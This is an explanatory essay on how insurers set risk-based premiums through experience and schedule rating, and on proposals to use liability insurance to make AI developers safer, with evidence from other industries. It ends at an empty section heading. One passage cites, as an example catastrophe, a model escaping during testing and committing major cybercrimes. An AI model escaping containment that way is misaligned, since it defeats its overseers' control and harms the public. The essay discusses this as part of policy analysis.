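# Experience rating and risk-based insurance premiums as incentives for AI safety

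## How insurers set premiums from past losses and safety controls

A risk-based premium is an insurance price that depends on the losses the insurer expects from a particular customer. Customers who become safer pay less, which gives them a financial reason to take care. Several scholars and companies propose pricing insurance this way for the companies that train AI models (developers) and those that put them to use (deployers). But insurers usually judge a customer's risk from past losses, and AI has so far produced few of them.

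Much of this insurance is liability insurance, which pays damages the insured owes to others. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay, and the deductible is the part of a loss the insured bears before the insurer pays. Moral hazard is the insured's weaker incentive to avoid a loss that the insurer will pay for. Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier customers to buy more cover when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. Risk-based premiums counter both problems because they restore part of the incentive to avoid losses and charge riskier customers more.

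US workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for medical care and lost wages when employees get hurt at work, has used experience rating for about a century, and its formula is public. Unlike ordinary liability insurance, it pays regardless of fault, but the actuary Jon Evans (2015), in *The Recent Review and Changes to the National Council on Compensation Insurance's...*, considers its rating methods generally applicable to other casualty insurance. The National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI) collects the data and calculates the ratings for most US states. California, Pennsylvania and a few others run their own systems.

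### From the class rate to the premium

An insurer first groups customers in the same line of work into a class. It estimates the class's total losses and divides them by a measure of exposure, which in workers' compensation is payroll, to get a class rate. NCCI's *ABCs of Experience Rating* gives the example of a roofing company that pays its roofers $200,000 a year and its office staff $70,000. The class rates per $100 of payroll are $63.17 for roofers and $0.75 for office staff. Multiplying each rate by the payroll it covers gives $126,340 for the roofers and $525 for the office staff, or $126,865 in all.

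Without an adjustment for past losses, a careful roofing company and a careless one of the same size pay the same premium. Experience rating adjusts the premium by the insured's own past losses. NCCI gives a commercial reason for doing this, which is that insurers would otherwise seek out the employers who cost less than their class and perhaps avoid the rest. In workers' compensation, the adjustment is a single factor called the experience modification, or "mod". A mod below 1 is a discount and a mod above 1 is a surcharge. The roofing company in the example has a mod of 1.25 and pays $158,581.

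The insurer may then apply schedule rating, which adjusts the premium for features it can observe before any loss, such as safety controls, inspections or audit results. If it gave this company a hypothetical 10 percent discount for good fall protection, the premium would drop to $142,723.

### How much weight a record deserves

A roofing company that goes three years without a claim may be careful, or it may be lucky. Actuaries deal with that doubt by taking a weighted average:

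premium = Z × own experience + (1 − Z) × class average

Z is the credibility of the record, a weight between 0 and 1. In the standard version, which actuaries call Bühlmann credibility,

Z = n / (n + k)

Here n is the amount of experience, in years or units of exposure. The value of k is the variance that chance alone produces in one insured's losses from year to year, divided by the variance among the true expected losses of the insureds in the class. When chance variation is large relative to the real differences among insureds, k is large and the insurer needs a long record before relying on it. A record with n equal to k gets half the weight.

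Suppose the class averages $1,000 a year in losses and one insured has averaged $400 a year over three years. With k = 7, Z is 0.3 and the premium, leaving out expenses, is $820. When losses are very rare, k is large. With k = 97, Z is 0.03 and the premium is $982, so the good record lowers it by only $18.

### The workers' compensation formula

NCCI applies credibility separately to the small and the large parts of losses. It cuts each claim at a dollar amount called the split point. The dollars up to the split point are the primary loss and the dollars above it are the excess loss. The formula, in Evans's notation, is

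mod = [Ap + W·Ae + (1 − W)·Ee + B] / (E + B)

- Ap and Ae are the employer's actual primary and excess losses over the years that count.
- E is the expected loss for an average employer with the same payroll in the same classes. Ee is the excess part of E, and Ep is the primary part.
- W is the weight on the employer's actual excess losses. It generally rises with the employer's size.
- B is the ballast, an amount in both the numerator and the denominator that holds the mod near 1.

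Actual excess losses get a weight of W, and expected excess losses get the remaining 1 − W. For an employer with a W of 0.10, nine-tenths of the weight is therefore on the class average, regardless of the employer's own losses.

Evans also writes the formula in a second way, which brings the credibilities into view:

mod = 1 + Zp·(Ap − Ep)/E + Ze·(Ae − Ee)/E

The credibility of primary losses, Zp, works out to E/(E + B), where E is expected losses and B is the ballast. The credibility of excess losses, Ze, is W times Zp. The formula for Zp has the same form as n/(n + k), with E as the amount of experience and B in place of k.

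Excess losses get less weight because chance affects how much an accident costs more than it affects whether the accident happens. NCCI gives the example of a fatal accident. Survivor benefits for a worker in their twenties with a spouse and three children would probably far exceed those for a worker in their fifties with no dependents, yet the employer's safety may be the same in both cases. In another NCCI example, an employer that had ten losses totalling $50,000 will generally cost more in future than one that had a single $50,000 loss, because any of the ten accidents could have turned out much worse.

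A hypothetical employer shows how strong the effect is. Its E is $100,000, Ee is $60,000, W is 0.10, B is $50,000 and the split point is $20,000. The denominator is $150,000, and (1 − W)·Ee + B adds $104,000 to the numerator in every case.

An employer whose losses total $100,000, the amount its class would predict, pays a 36 percent surcharge if they come from ten claims of $10,000 and gets a 12 percent discount if they come from one claim. The ten claims all fall below the split point, so Ap is $100,000, Ae is zero, and the mod is 204,000/150,000, or 1.36. The single claim splits into $20,000 of primary loss and $80,000 of excess loss, and only a tenth of the excess counts, so the mod is 132,000/150,000, or 0.88. With no claims, the mod is 104,000/150,000, or 0.69.

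The invented values are close to real ones. NCCI's *Advisory Loss Costs* (2025) for Texas, in force from July 2026, has a split point of $16,000 and, for an employer with expected losses of $100,000, a W of 0.16 and a B of $32,430. If Ee stays at $60,000, the results hardly change:

| Losses over the rating period | Mod, invented values | Mod, Texas values from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten claims of $10,000 | 1.36 | 1.38 |
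| One claim of $100,000 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| No claims | 0.69 | 0.63 |

In NCCI's sample worksheet, an employer's countable losses are $100,569, which is 43 percent below the $176,190 expected for its class. Its experience modification factor is still 1.00 because its primary losses were higher than expected.

Severity counts for even less among the largest claims. NCCI drops the part of any claim above a cap, which in Texas is now $113,500. For the Texas employer in the table, a single claim gives a mod of 0.86 whether it is for $113,500 or $5 million. The cap makes sense if the aim is to predict next year's losses, since one disaster is weak evidence about the next. But the capped mod gives employers little incentive to prevent disasters, and an employer who cares only about the premium would do better to focus on preventing sprains and cuts.

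A clean record also earns a large employer a bigger percentage discount than a small one, because three years without claims at a small firm could easily be luck. For a Texas employer with no claims and a 60 percent share of excess in its expected losses, the mod is 0.88 if expected losses are $10,000, 0.63 if they are $100,000, and 0.34 if they are $1 million. The discount therefore rises from 12 percent for the smallest of these employers to 66 percent for the largest.

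### The split point, and which years count

For many years the split point was $5,000 everywhere. The average claim for 2006 policies cost more than twice what it had in the late 1990s, so a growing share of each ordinary claim fell into the lightly weighted excess part. According to Evans, NCCI found the problem by sorting employers by mod into five equal groups and comparing each group's later losses with its premiums. If the mod works, the groups with high mods should have high losses relative to premium before it is applied, and all five groups should look alike afterward. For the 2006 policies, the mod left 8 percent of the original variance among the groups with a $5,000 split point and 2 percent with $15,000. With $50,000 it left 87 percent, presumably because dollars that depend mostly on luck then got full weight.

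These results show that past losses predict future ones in a line of insurance where claims are common. But they are averages over very large groups, and mods can be accurate on average for a fifth of all employers while being wrong for many of the firms in that group.

NCCI then raised the split point to $15,000 over three years, and increases for inflation brought it to $18,500 by 2023. Since then, each state has had its own split point. NCCI's target is for primary losses to average about 40 percent of expected losses in every state, according to *How does NCCI plan to accomplish performance improvement?* by SAIF, an Oregon insurer. In Louisiana, where claims are expensive, the split point rose to $38,000 in May 2024, according to LWCC's *Understanding Upcoming E-Mod Changes* (2023). Utah's fell to $13,300, according to a table compiled for a brokerage's clients in *NCCI Changes to 2024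 Experience Mod Rating Data* (Karas and Bizer, 2024).

*NCCI's Experience Rating Plan Manual for Workers Compensation and Employers Liability Insurance*, which O'Brien, Mattei and colleagues (2024) filed in Texas, bases a mod on the policies that began between 21 and 57 months before the rating date, usually three years of policies. For a rating date of January 1, 2027, these are the employer's policies of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The most recent policies are left out because insurers need time to see what claims will cost and to report them. This gap delays the employer's reward for improving safety. A machine guard installed in January 2026 first affects the mod of January 2028, and all three years in the formula don't reflect it until 2030.

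The reward can still be worthwhile because each claim stays in the calculation for about three years. Karas and Bizer estimate that each dollar kept out of primary losses saves $2.50 in future premiums, but this is a broker's rule of thumb, and the formula implies a different figure for each size of employer. A deductible acts faster because the insured bears its share of each claim immediately. Under the Texas schedule, a $10,000 per-claim deductible shifts 13.5 to about 42 percent of expected losses to the employer, depending on how severe injuries tend to be in its line of work.

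Experience rating also gives employers a reason to hide losses. An employer can lower its mod by preventing an injury, or by paying the medical bills itself and not reporting the injury. Evans explains that NCCI counts only 30 percent of any claim that involves medical bills but no lost wages, to reduce the incentive to hide small claims. Whether experience rating reduces accidents or only reports of them is an empirical question.

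Many employers are too small or too new for experience rating. In Texas an employer needs $10,000 of premium over the latest two years, or an average of $5,000 a year, to qualify. An employer below that threshold, or a new business with no data, has a mod of 1.00 however safe or dangerous it is. Some insurers apply simpler rules to some of these employers. Under SAIF's *January 1, 2026 rate memo* (2026), an employer too small for a mod gets a 10 percent discount if it had no claims in the rating period.

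### Schedule rating

Under schedule rating, the insurer, or an inspector it trusts, examines the customer and adjusts the premium up or down for what it finds. A new business with no losses on file can therefore get credit for good equipment, trained staff and a sound safety plan. A warehouse owner who installs sprinklers can get the discount on the next policy, without waiting for several years to pass without a fire. The owner also knows which action earns the credit, whereas an employer with a high experience mod learns only that its losses were high and has to work out why.

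For a safety discount to work, the insurer has to be able to observe the control. Sprinklers are easy to check and hard to remove. A rule that roofers must always clip on a harness is harder to check, because the insurer can read the rule and count the harnesses but isn't there to see whether roofers use them. If the discount depends on documents, the cheapest way for a firm to earn it is to produce the documents, whether or not its roofers follow the rule.

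The insurer also has to know how much the control reduces losses, since a fair discount is the share of expected losses that the control prevents. It usually learns this by comparing insureds who have the control with insureds who do not. With schedule rating, the insurer can therefore price coverage for a customer who has no loss record, but it still needs loss data from other insureds, unless engineering tests or experiments can replace that data.

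Even with plenty of loss data, an insurer can overestimate how much a control reduces losses, because firms that install it may also be more careful in other ways. An insurer that only wants to predict losses can still treat such a control as a sign of a careful firm and price accordingly. But a discount for it fails as an incentive, because careless firms will install the control too and go on having accidents. Insurers also risk crediting the same control twice. A control that has been in place for years has already lowered the firm's mod, so a schedule credit should cover only the part of its effect that past losses do not yet reflect.

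Insurers have considerable freedom to vary prices beyond the mod. SAIF's 2026 memo lists nine price tiers for its ordinary customers, with multipliers from 1.13 to 2.10 on the same underlying rates. Before volume discounts, an employer in the most expensive tier pays 86 percent more than one in the cheapest tier with the same payroll, class and mod. Most employers could not create a gap that large through their own claims record, but the memo contains no criteria for placing an employer in a tier. An employer that does not know how to qualify for a cheaper tier cannot respond to the price difference.

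## The economic theory of premiums and care, and the proposals to insure AI developers

A developer that knows which safeguard earns a discount will still install it only if the saving exceeds the cost. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1960s. Mark Pauly argued in 1968 that insured patients use more medical care because they pay less for it, so moral hazard is ordinary economic behavior rather than a sign of bad character. Steven Shavell applied the idea to precautions in 1979, concluding that an insurer should leave customers part of each loss if it cannot observe how careful they are. An insurer that can observe their care can instead cover losses in full and charge careful customers less.

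In 1986 Shavell analyzed the separate problem of judgment-proof companies, which could cause more damage than they can pay for. Such a company has too little reason to prevent that damage, because it can lose no more than it owns. Insurance can help, because a premium based on the whole harm makes the company pay in advance even for damage that exceeds its assets.

### When a safeguard pays for itself

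Suppose a developer with $200 million in assets has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $1 billion harm, for which it would be liable. A safeguard costing $5 million a year would cut the chance to 1 percent. It would prevent $10 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth having. Whether the developer buys it depends on the insurance. (The premiums here leave out the insurer's expenses and profit.)

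| Insurance | What the developer saves each year with the safeguard | Does it cover the $5 million cost? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million, which is 1 percent of the $200 million it could lose | No |
| Full cover at a flat premium | Nothing, since the insurer pays for the harm and the premium stays the same | No |
| Full cover at a premium that tracks the safeguard | $10 million, as the premium falls from $20 million to $10 million | Yes |
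| Cover up to $100 million at a premium that tracks the safeguard | $3 million, made up of $1 million off the premium and $2 million less expected loss of its own assets | No |

With a $100 million limit, the harm would still bankrupt the developer, and $700 million of the damage would go unpaid. The safeguard pays for itself only if the policy limit is at least $300 million. At that limit, the developer and its insurer together have $500 million at stake, and 1 percent of that is $5 million.

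The insurer must also be able to observe the developer's care. Even with full cover, the safeguard pays for itself only if the insurer's discount reflects at least half of the safeguard's effect. Past losses are little help in setting that discount, because the developer's chance of going ten years without a loss is 82 percent if it lacks the safeguard and 90 percent if it has it. The discount therefore has to come from schedule rating.

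Finally, the developer has to expect that courts will make it pay. Gaps in liability compound gaps in what the insurer can observe. If the developer would be liable for only 70 percent of such harms, and the discount reflects only 70 percent of the safeguard's effect, a fully insured developer would save only $4.9 million in premiums by adopting the safeguard. That is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer does without it.

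A judgment-proof developer would not choose full cover, because it expects to lose only $4 million a year uninsured and full cover would cost it $20 million. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, treats this as the standard argument for compulsory insurance and cites Kyle Logue's *Solving the Judgment-Proof Problem* (1993).

The example treats $200 million as all the owners can lose, but bankruptcy would also cost them their future profits. In a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, which Trout discusses, firms that are more likely to fail because of a lawsuit than because of poor sales may take more care than a solvent firm would, while firms that are more likely to fail because of poor sales take even less care than the simple judgment-proof model predicts. An AI startup that is burning through its cash could easily be in the second group.

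### Do insurers act as regulators?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, in an article for the Cato Institute, argue that private insurers can regulate safety better than governments do. Once customers have paid their premiums, an insurer gains from every loss they avoid. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, lower its premiums and win customers from rivals. It can also pool data from many customers, and it often knows better than they do how much a precaution reduces risk. Ben-Shahar and Logue compare risk-based premiums to a tax on pollution. The insurer charges careless customers more, and each customer decides whether a precaution is worth its cost.

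According to Trout, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz reply that insurers often lack the incentive to do this research. Suppose an insurer spends $3 million to discover the safeguard in the example. Once the developer has installed it, the insurer can lose the customer, either because a rival that did not pay for the research offers the lower premium or because the developer decides it is now safe enough to drop its cover.

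Abraham and Schwarcz also object to calling it regulation when an insurer merely offsets carelessness that insurance has caused. In the example, a fully insured developer whose discount reflects a fifth of the safeguard's effect saves $2 million by adopting it, the same amount it would save without insurance. With a smaller discount, the developer has less reason to take care than it would without insurance.

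The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since even the skeptics, Trout reports, think specialized insurers can be good at reducing losses. A mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, also has a direct interest in keeping its owners' losses down. Whether insurance reduces losses therefore depends largely on who sells it.

### Weil's liability proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants liability law to make AI developers pay for the risk they impose on others. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he describes AI development as an activity that puts third parties at risk even though they have no part in the transaction.

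Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and declining to build the system does not count as one. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends strict liability for some AI harms, under which the victim need not prove carelessness. This raises the share of harms for which the developer expects to pay. Mark Geistfeld objects in The ALI Adviser that wider liability would substantially raise the cost of compensating injuries through insurance, and that the usual argument for strict liability ignores this cost.

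Weil does not think insurance can substitute for liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, point out that companies have no reason to insure against harms they won't have to pay for. Requiring them to buy insurance does not solve the problem, because the insurer bases its premium on the claims it expects to pay, not on how much harm the company does. If a legal safe harbor removed 90 percent of the developer's liability in the example, the fair premium for full cover would fall to $2 million, and the safeguard would save the developer only $1 million.

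Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. Before training, the required amount would depend on the capabilities the developer expects, and before deployment, on those it has measured. A developer could proceed only if an insurer would sell it the required coverage at a price it could afford. This addresses the problem of low coverage limits, as long as someone can judge how much harm a given capability could do.

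Some harms would be too large for any insurance policy to cover. Weil writes in Noema that a company already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets worse. He proposes that courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a small harm could have been a catastrophe. Suppose a developer's practices carry a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and also cause a minor incident once every ten years on average. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 million a year. If courts added $100 million in punitive damages to each minor incident, the developer would pay that $10 million a year on average, before any catastrophe happened. If its insurance covered punitive damages, the premium could reflect that cost.

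US courts award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that did not happen. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change this.

Weil himself raises a more basic difficulty. Because the developer pays only when a minor incident occurs, it can cut its bill by preventing minor incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In the example, halving the rate of minor incidents would save it $5 million a year even if the trillion-dollar risk stayed the same. Weil wants the damages formula to give heavy weight to how closely the minor harm and the catastrophe are linked, so that developers gain most from measures that reduce both. Courts would have to estimate that link from few cases.

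The mechanism also depends on minor incidents occurring. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that it would not work for dangers unlikely to give any warning. If the minor incident happened once in a thousand years, the punitive damages would have to be $10 billion, which many developers could not pay.

### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout thinks insurance can make the public safer than liability alone would only where something already makes companies too careless. He finds several such causes among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. They are racing for market share, and each pays the full cost of safety research that its rivals can use. One company's accident could ruin the whole industry's reputation, and founders tend to be overconfident about rare disasters. Trout finished the research before he joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting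 Company, an AI insurance startup, but an insurance mandate could enlarge the market he now works in.

He gives less weight to judgment-proofness, at least for the richest companies. He estimates that the most cover any company can buy is about $20 billion, and Alphabet or Microsoft could pay that much from its own resources. An uninsured developer that can pay for the whole $1 billion harm saves $10 million a year by using the safeguard. If it had full cover from an insurer whose discount reflected 60 percent of the safeguard's effect, it would save only $6 million. Compulsory insurance therefore weakens such a developer's incentive to take care unless it corrects one of the other problems.

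Fair premiums alone would not correct the race for market share because, as Trout notes, each company would face the same trade-off between safety and speed as before. Premiums could do more about overconfidence. A founder who thinks the danger is a tenth of its true size values the safeguard at no more than $1 million, even if the company could pay for the whole harm. A premium based on the insurer's estimate would correct this mistake. Trout relies mostly on other tools for the remaining problems. Insurers can refuse to cover developers that lack certain protections, inspect those they do cover, and pay for safety research that benefits all of them.

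His mandate would apply to a few frontier developers and to specific catastrophic risks, with policy limits of about $2 billion or more. Policies would have to cover harms that insurers usually exclude, such as failures of critical infrastructure or attacks with biological weapons. Developers could not meet the requirement with a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent, because a captive is too close to its parent to act as a check on it.

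Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might sell policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. He expects the market to fail for coverage much above $500 million. He proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual insurer and, if they do not, having the government compel insurers to cover them through a joint pool, as it did for nuclear power.

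Either insurer would probably have no competitors, so no rival could poach the developers it had made safer. That would answer Abraham and Schwarcz's objection about rivals. With $2 billion at stake on each policy, the insurer also could not rely on waiting for claims and adjusting its prices afterward. But under negligence law, a monopoly insurer can hold down claims by keeping standards low across the industry, because courts tend to judge a company against its industry's normal practice. Trout thinks strict liability would work better with his plan, partly for this reason.

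Trout contrasts this with a broad, shallow mandate, under which many developers and deployers would carry perhaps $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. He expects insurers to compete for this business by underpricing it, and to learn from claims as they arrive. With so many small policies, insurers would do little to make any one customer safer. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed, and the largest companies would use captives. Much of the cover would go to small product accidents, which he thinks customers already give companies good reason to prevent.

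The $100 million limit matches the last row of the table, where the safeguard saves the developer only $3 million. But a broad mandate would have the advantage of producing the many small claims that experience rating needs. A narrow mandate on rare catastrophes would produce almost no claims, so the insurer would have to judge care by inspection.

### Pricing how much developers do

Many critics doubt that insurers can judge how careful a developer is. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, think insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that make firms safer. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the controls those customers describe exist. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical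 for AI Governance*, replies that insurers can attack a live AI system to find its weaknesses, which is far cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant. He accepts that the technology changes so fast that any assessment will go out of date.

Trout falls back on the distinction between the care level, which is how cautiously a company does something, and the activity level, which is how much of it the company does. An insurer that knows only a developer's size, deployment scale and sectors cannot reward the safeguard in the example, but it can charge more to a developer that deploys more widely. If doubling deployment would raise the chance of the $1 billion harm from 2 to 4 percent, a premium based on scale would rise by $20 million, and the developer would have to weigh that against the extra revenue. Trout believes competition is making developers deploy too fast and too widely, so he considers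 this a benefit even if careful and careless developers pay the same rate.

The argument is sound, but the effect could be small. At 6 to 10 percent of the limit, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Trout expects the major developers to be able to afford the premiums, and he quotes a projected 2025 revenue of $13 billion for OpenAI, which is at least 65 times that cost. The premium might also fail to reflect some of the risk. One of Trout's examples of a catastrophe is a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes, which could happen to a developer that had deployed nothing. A premium that also depended on the computing power used in training would reflect that risk better.

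### Insurers in place of certifiers

Several US proposals would have private organizations certify developers' safety. The FRONTIER Act, which members of the House introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers to audit them. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would typically choose and pay these verifiers, giving the verifiers a reason to be lenient. He compares them to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. He would instead require developers to carry liability insurance and have insurers assess them, because an insurer that clears a dangerous developer has to pay for the harm. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers were solvent.

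But developers would choose and pay their insurers too, and an insurer that charges too little may not find out for a long time. Suppose an insurer charges $10 million to cover the developer without the safeguard, whose expected losses are $20 million. The low price wins the customer, and the insurer has a 90 percent chance of going five years without a claim. Weil's argument is strongest for harms common enough that underpricing soon costs the insurer money. He accepts that insurers have no more at stake than paid auditors when a catastrophe would cost more than the insurers could pay, and he would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

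Weil would base premiums on what insurers can observe before any loss, including training compute, safety evaluations and the scope of deployment. Developers whose systems were hard to evaluate would pay more, which would give them a reason to be open. The year before, Weil and Arnold had dismissed a tax on AI risk as impractical because they thought nobody could feasibly measure that risk in advance. But a premium that rewards care before any loss requires much the same measurement. Weil answers that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to cover the risk. However, an insurer can sell a policy at such a price without knowing the right discount for a safeguard.

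### Harms beyond any policy

Even a $2 billion limit is small compared with the largest harms. If the harm in the example were $100 billion, halving its chance from 2 to 1 percent would be worth $1 billion a year to society. A developer with $200 million in assets and a $2 billion policy would save only $22 million a year, so it would have no financial reason to buy a safeguard that cost more than that.

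Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them cannot pay. If five developers each had $200 million and one of them caused the original $1 billion harm, that developer would still lose only its own $200 million, so its safeguard would still save it just $2 million a year. The safeguard would also save its four rivals a combined $8 million a year, and the plan relies on this giving them a reason to monitor the developer and press it to be careful.

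*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover these risks and charge developers a fee based on how much risk they create. The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers themselves, with a scoring method meant to reward honest answers. The fee could then account for catastrophes that have never happened, but its accuracy would depend on the experts' judgment.

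Weil argues that insurance against smaller harms will also reduce larger ones, because both require many of the same precautions, such as security against model theft, containment during testing and close monitoring of AI agents. He cites a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which safeguards and containment failed in ways that could also lead to far worse harm. Where the precautions overlap, a discount for preventing ordinary claims also pays for some protection against catastrophe, but a safeguard that prevents only extreme cases would earn almost no discount.

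## Measured effects of risk-based premiums in other industries

Safety discounts and moral hazard have opposite effects on accident rates, and we cannot tell from theory which is stronger in practice. The net effect is hard to measure because accident rates change for many reasons and people who buy insurance often differ from people who don't. The most informative studies use a change in law that altered one group's insurance but not a similar group's.

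### Workers' compensation

Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi, in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* (1989), combined a 1982 household survey with federal counts of deaths at work. Benefits for injured workers vary from state to state, and higher benefits mean higher premiums for employers. They estimated that death rates would be over 20 percent higher without workers' compensation, and concluded that the pressure higher premiums put on employers at least offset any moral hazard.

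Every state had workers' compensation, so the 20 percent figure is an extrapolation well beyond the data. The survey covers a single year, and states with generous benefits may have had safer workplaces for other reasons. The study also measures the effect of the whole insurance system, and experience rating is only one part of it.

Deaths are still a better measure of safety than claims. In *Workers' Compensation and the Distribution of Occupational Injuries*, a study of 2,798 manufacturing sites, higher benefits were associated with more nonfatal injuries of most kinds but fewer deaths. A likely reason is that generous benefits encourage workers to report injuries and take time off, while deaths are recorded regardless of benefits. Claims can therefore rise even as a factory becomes safer.

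Studies of experience rating mostly suggest that it reduces injuries. In *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating*, Tompa, Cullen and McLeod (2012) found six studies of its introduction and seven of how strongly premiums responded to losses. They judged the evidence "moderate" that introducing experience rating and making premiums respond more strongly to losses both reduce the frequency of injuries, and that a stronger response also makes injuries less severe. "Moderate" refers to the number, quality and consistency of the studies, not the size of the effect.

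An earlier review from Tompa's group, *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms* (2007), also covered government enforcement. It rated the evidence as moderate for experience rating and strong for actual citations and penalties. Most of the studies of experience rating used crude measures or natural experiments, so the difference in ratings may partly reflect better research on penalties.

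Another weakness of these studies is that an employer can reduce its claims without reducing its injuries. By the brokers' rule of thumb, each dollar of primary loss adds $2.50 to later premiums, so an employer that secretly pays $5,000 to settle a claim for lost wages would save $12,500 in later premiums. If the claim involved only medical bills, 30 percent of it would count and the employer would save $3,750, which is less than it paid. But this discount gives employers a reason to bring injured workers back on light duty before they can claim lost wages, whether or not they have recovered.

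Employers seem to respond to experience rating with both more effort on safety and more aggressive management of claims, including contesting them. Terry Thomason and Silvana Pozzebon, who surveyed firms in Quebec, reported in 2002 that experience rating was associated with both. *A critical review of literature on experience rating in workers' compensation systems* (Mansfield, MacEachen and colleagues, 2012) examined how researchers had framed and interpreted such findings. In a presentation of the review, Mansfield (2012) listed the return of blame and the shifting of costs among its main themes. Some of the measured fall in injuries is therefore probably a fall in reporting, but the reviews do not estimate how much.

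### Underground fuel tanks

Gas stations provide a cleaner test of risk-based premiums. In the late 1980s the US government began requiring owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to cover these costs. Such funds typically charged about $100 per tank each year, whatever the tank's condition, and got most of their money from gasoline taxes.

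By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's switch.

The private premiums depended heavily on the equipment. In 2004 the insurer Zurich charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A previous leak added only 10 to 20 percent, so most of the incentive came from schedule rating.

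The premium savings were large enough to affect decisions. Yin and colleagues calculated that an owner with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks would save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year sooner. Delaying the work by a year was worth about $2,700, so replacing them early was cheaper. Under a state fund, the owner would have saved nothing on insurance by doing so.

| State | Insurance from mid-1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1996–2003 | Fall |
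|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private, priced by risk | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules were forcing owners to upgrade or close old tanks. Michigan's yearly rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23 percent of Michigan's original rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that the extra decline meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years, saving about $400 million in cleanup costs.

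About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout the period. These stations cut their number of tanks by 16 percent, while similar stations in Illinois hardly changed theirs. The other half came from closures, because the stations that closed in Michigan had leaked more than those that closed in Illinois, though the share that closed was no larger.

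Michigan also had older tanks and more leaks to begin with, so it had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 per 100 facilities without any change in insurance. On that assumption, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks rather than 3,000. The switch did more than change prices, since one of three insurers in a 1997 comparison refused to cover unprotected steel tanks from 1975.

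Owners with private insurance had a reason to conceal leaks, because a leak raised their premium. Yin and colleagues doubt that many did. The penalty for failing to report a suspected leak was $11,000 a day, buyers usually test the soil before buying a station, and regulators required an inspection when an owner removed a tank. Employers who conceal a worker's sprained back face much less risk of discovery.

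### Car insurance

Some car insurers offer discounts to drivers who let a device record their driving. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied the first major US program of this kind. Their data cover more than one million customers between 2012 and 2016, according to NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market*. Drivers who joined became 30 percent safer while the insurer monitored them.

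Safer drivers were also more likely to join the monitoring program, which helps the insurer sort its customers by risk but doesn't by itself prevent accidents. The 30 percent figure applies to volunteers, and drivers who refuse monitoring might respond differently if it were mandatory. Many drivers did refuse, and the insurer had to offer large discounts to persuade people to join.

Zhu (2017) also found, from sensor data, that people drove more safely after signing up for such insurance. These programs give drivers feedback as well as discounts, so the discounts may not explain all of the improvement.

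Insurance that does not track how people drive may make them less careful. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied US states from 1970 to 1998, when many made insurance compulsory. The laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points. Cohen and Dehejia used the laws to isolate the effect of being insured, and estimated that each one-percentage-point drop in the share of uninsured drivers raised traffic deaths by about 2 percent.

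By that estimate, a typical law would have increased deaths by about 5 percent. But when the researchers compared deaths directly, they found no consistent change under the laws. They suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured became more careful because they were now breaking the law, which masked the harm done by newly insured drivers. That is possible, but the direct comparison does not show the effect on which the 2 percent figure depends. *On the Road Again*, a later study of US states from 1982 to 2006, offers some support for that effect, since deaths were higher where states had raised the minimum cover that drivers must buy.

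### Pollution insurance in China

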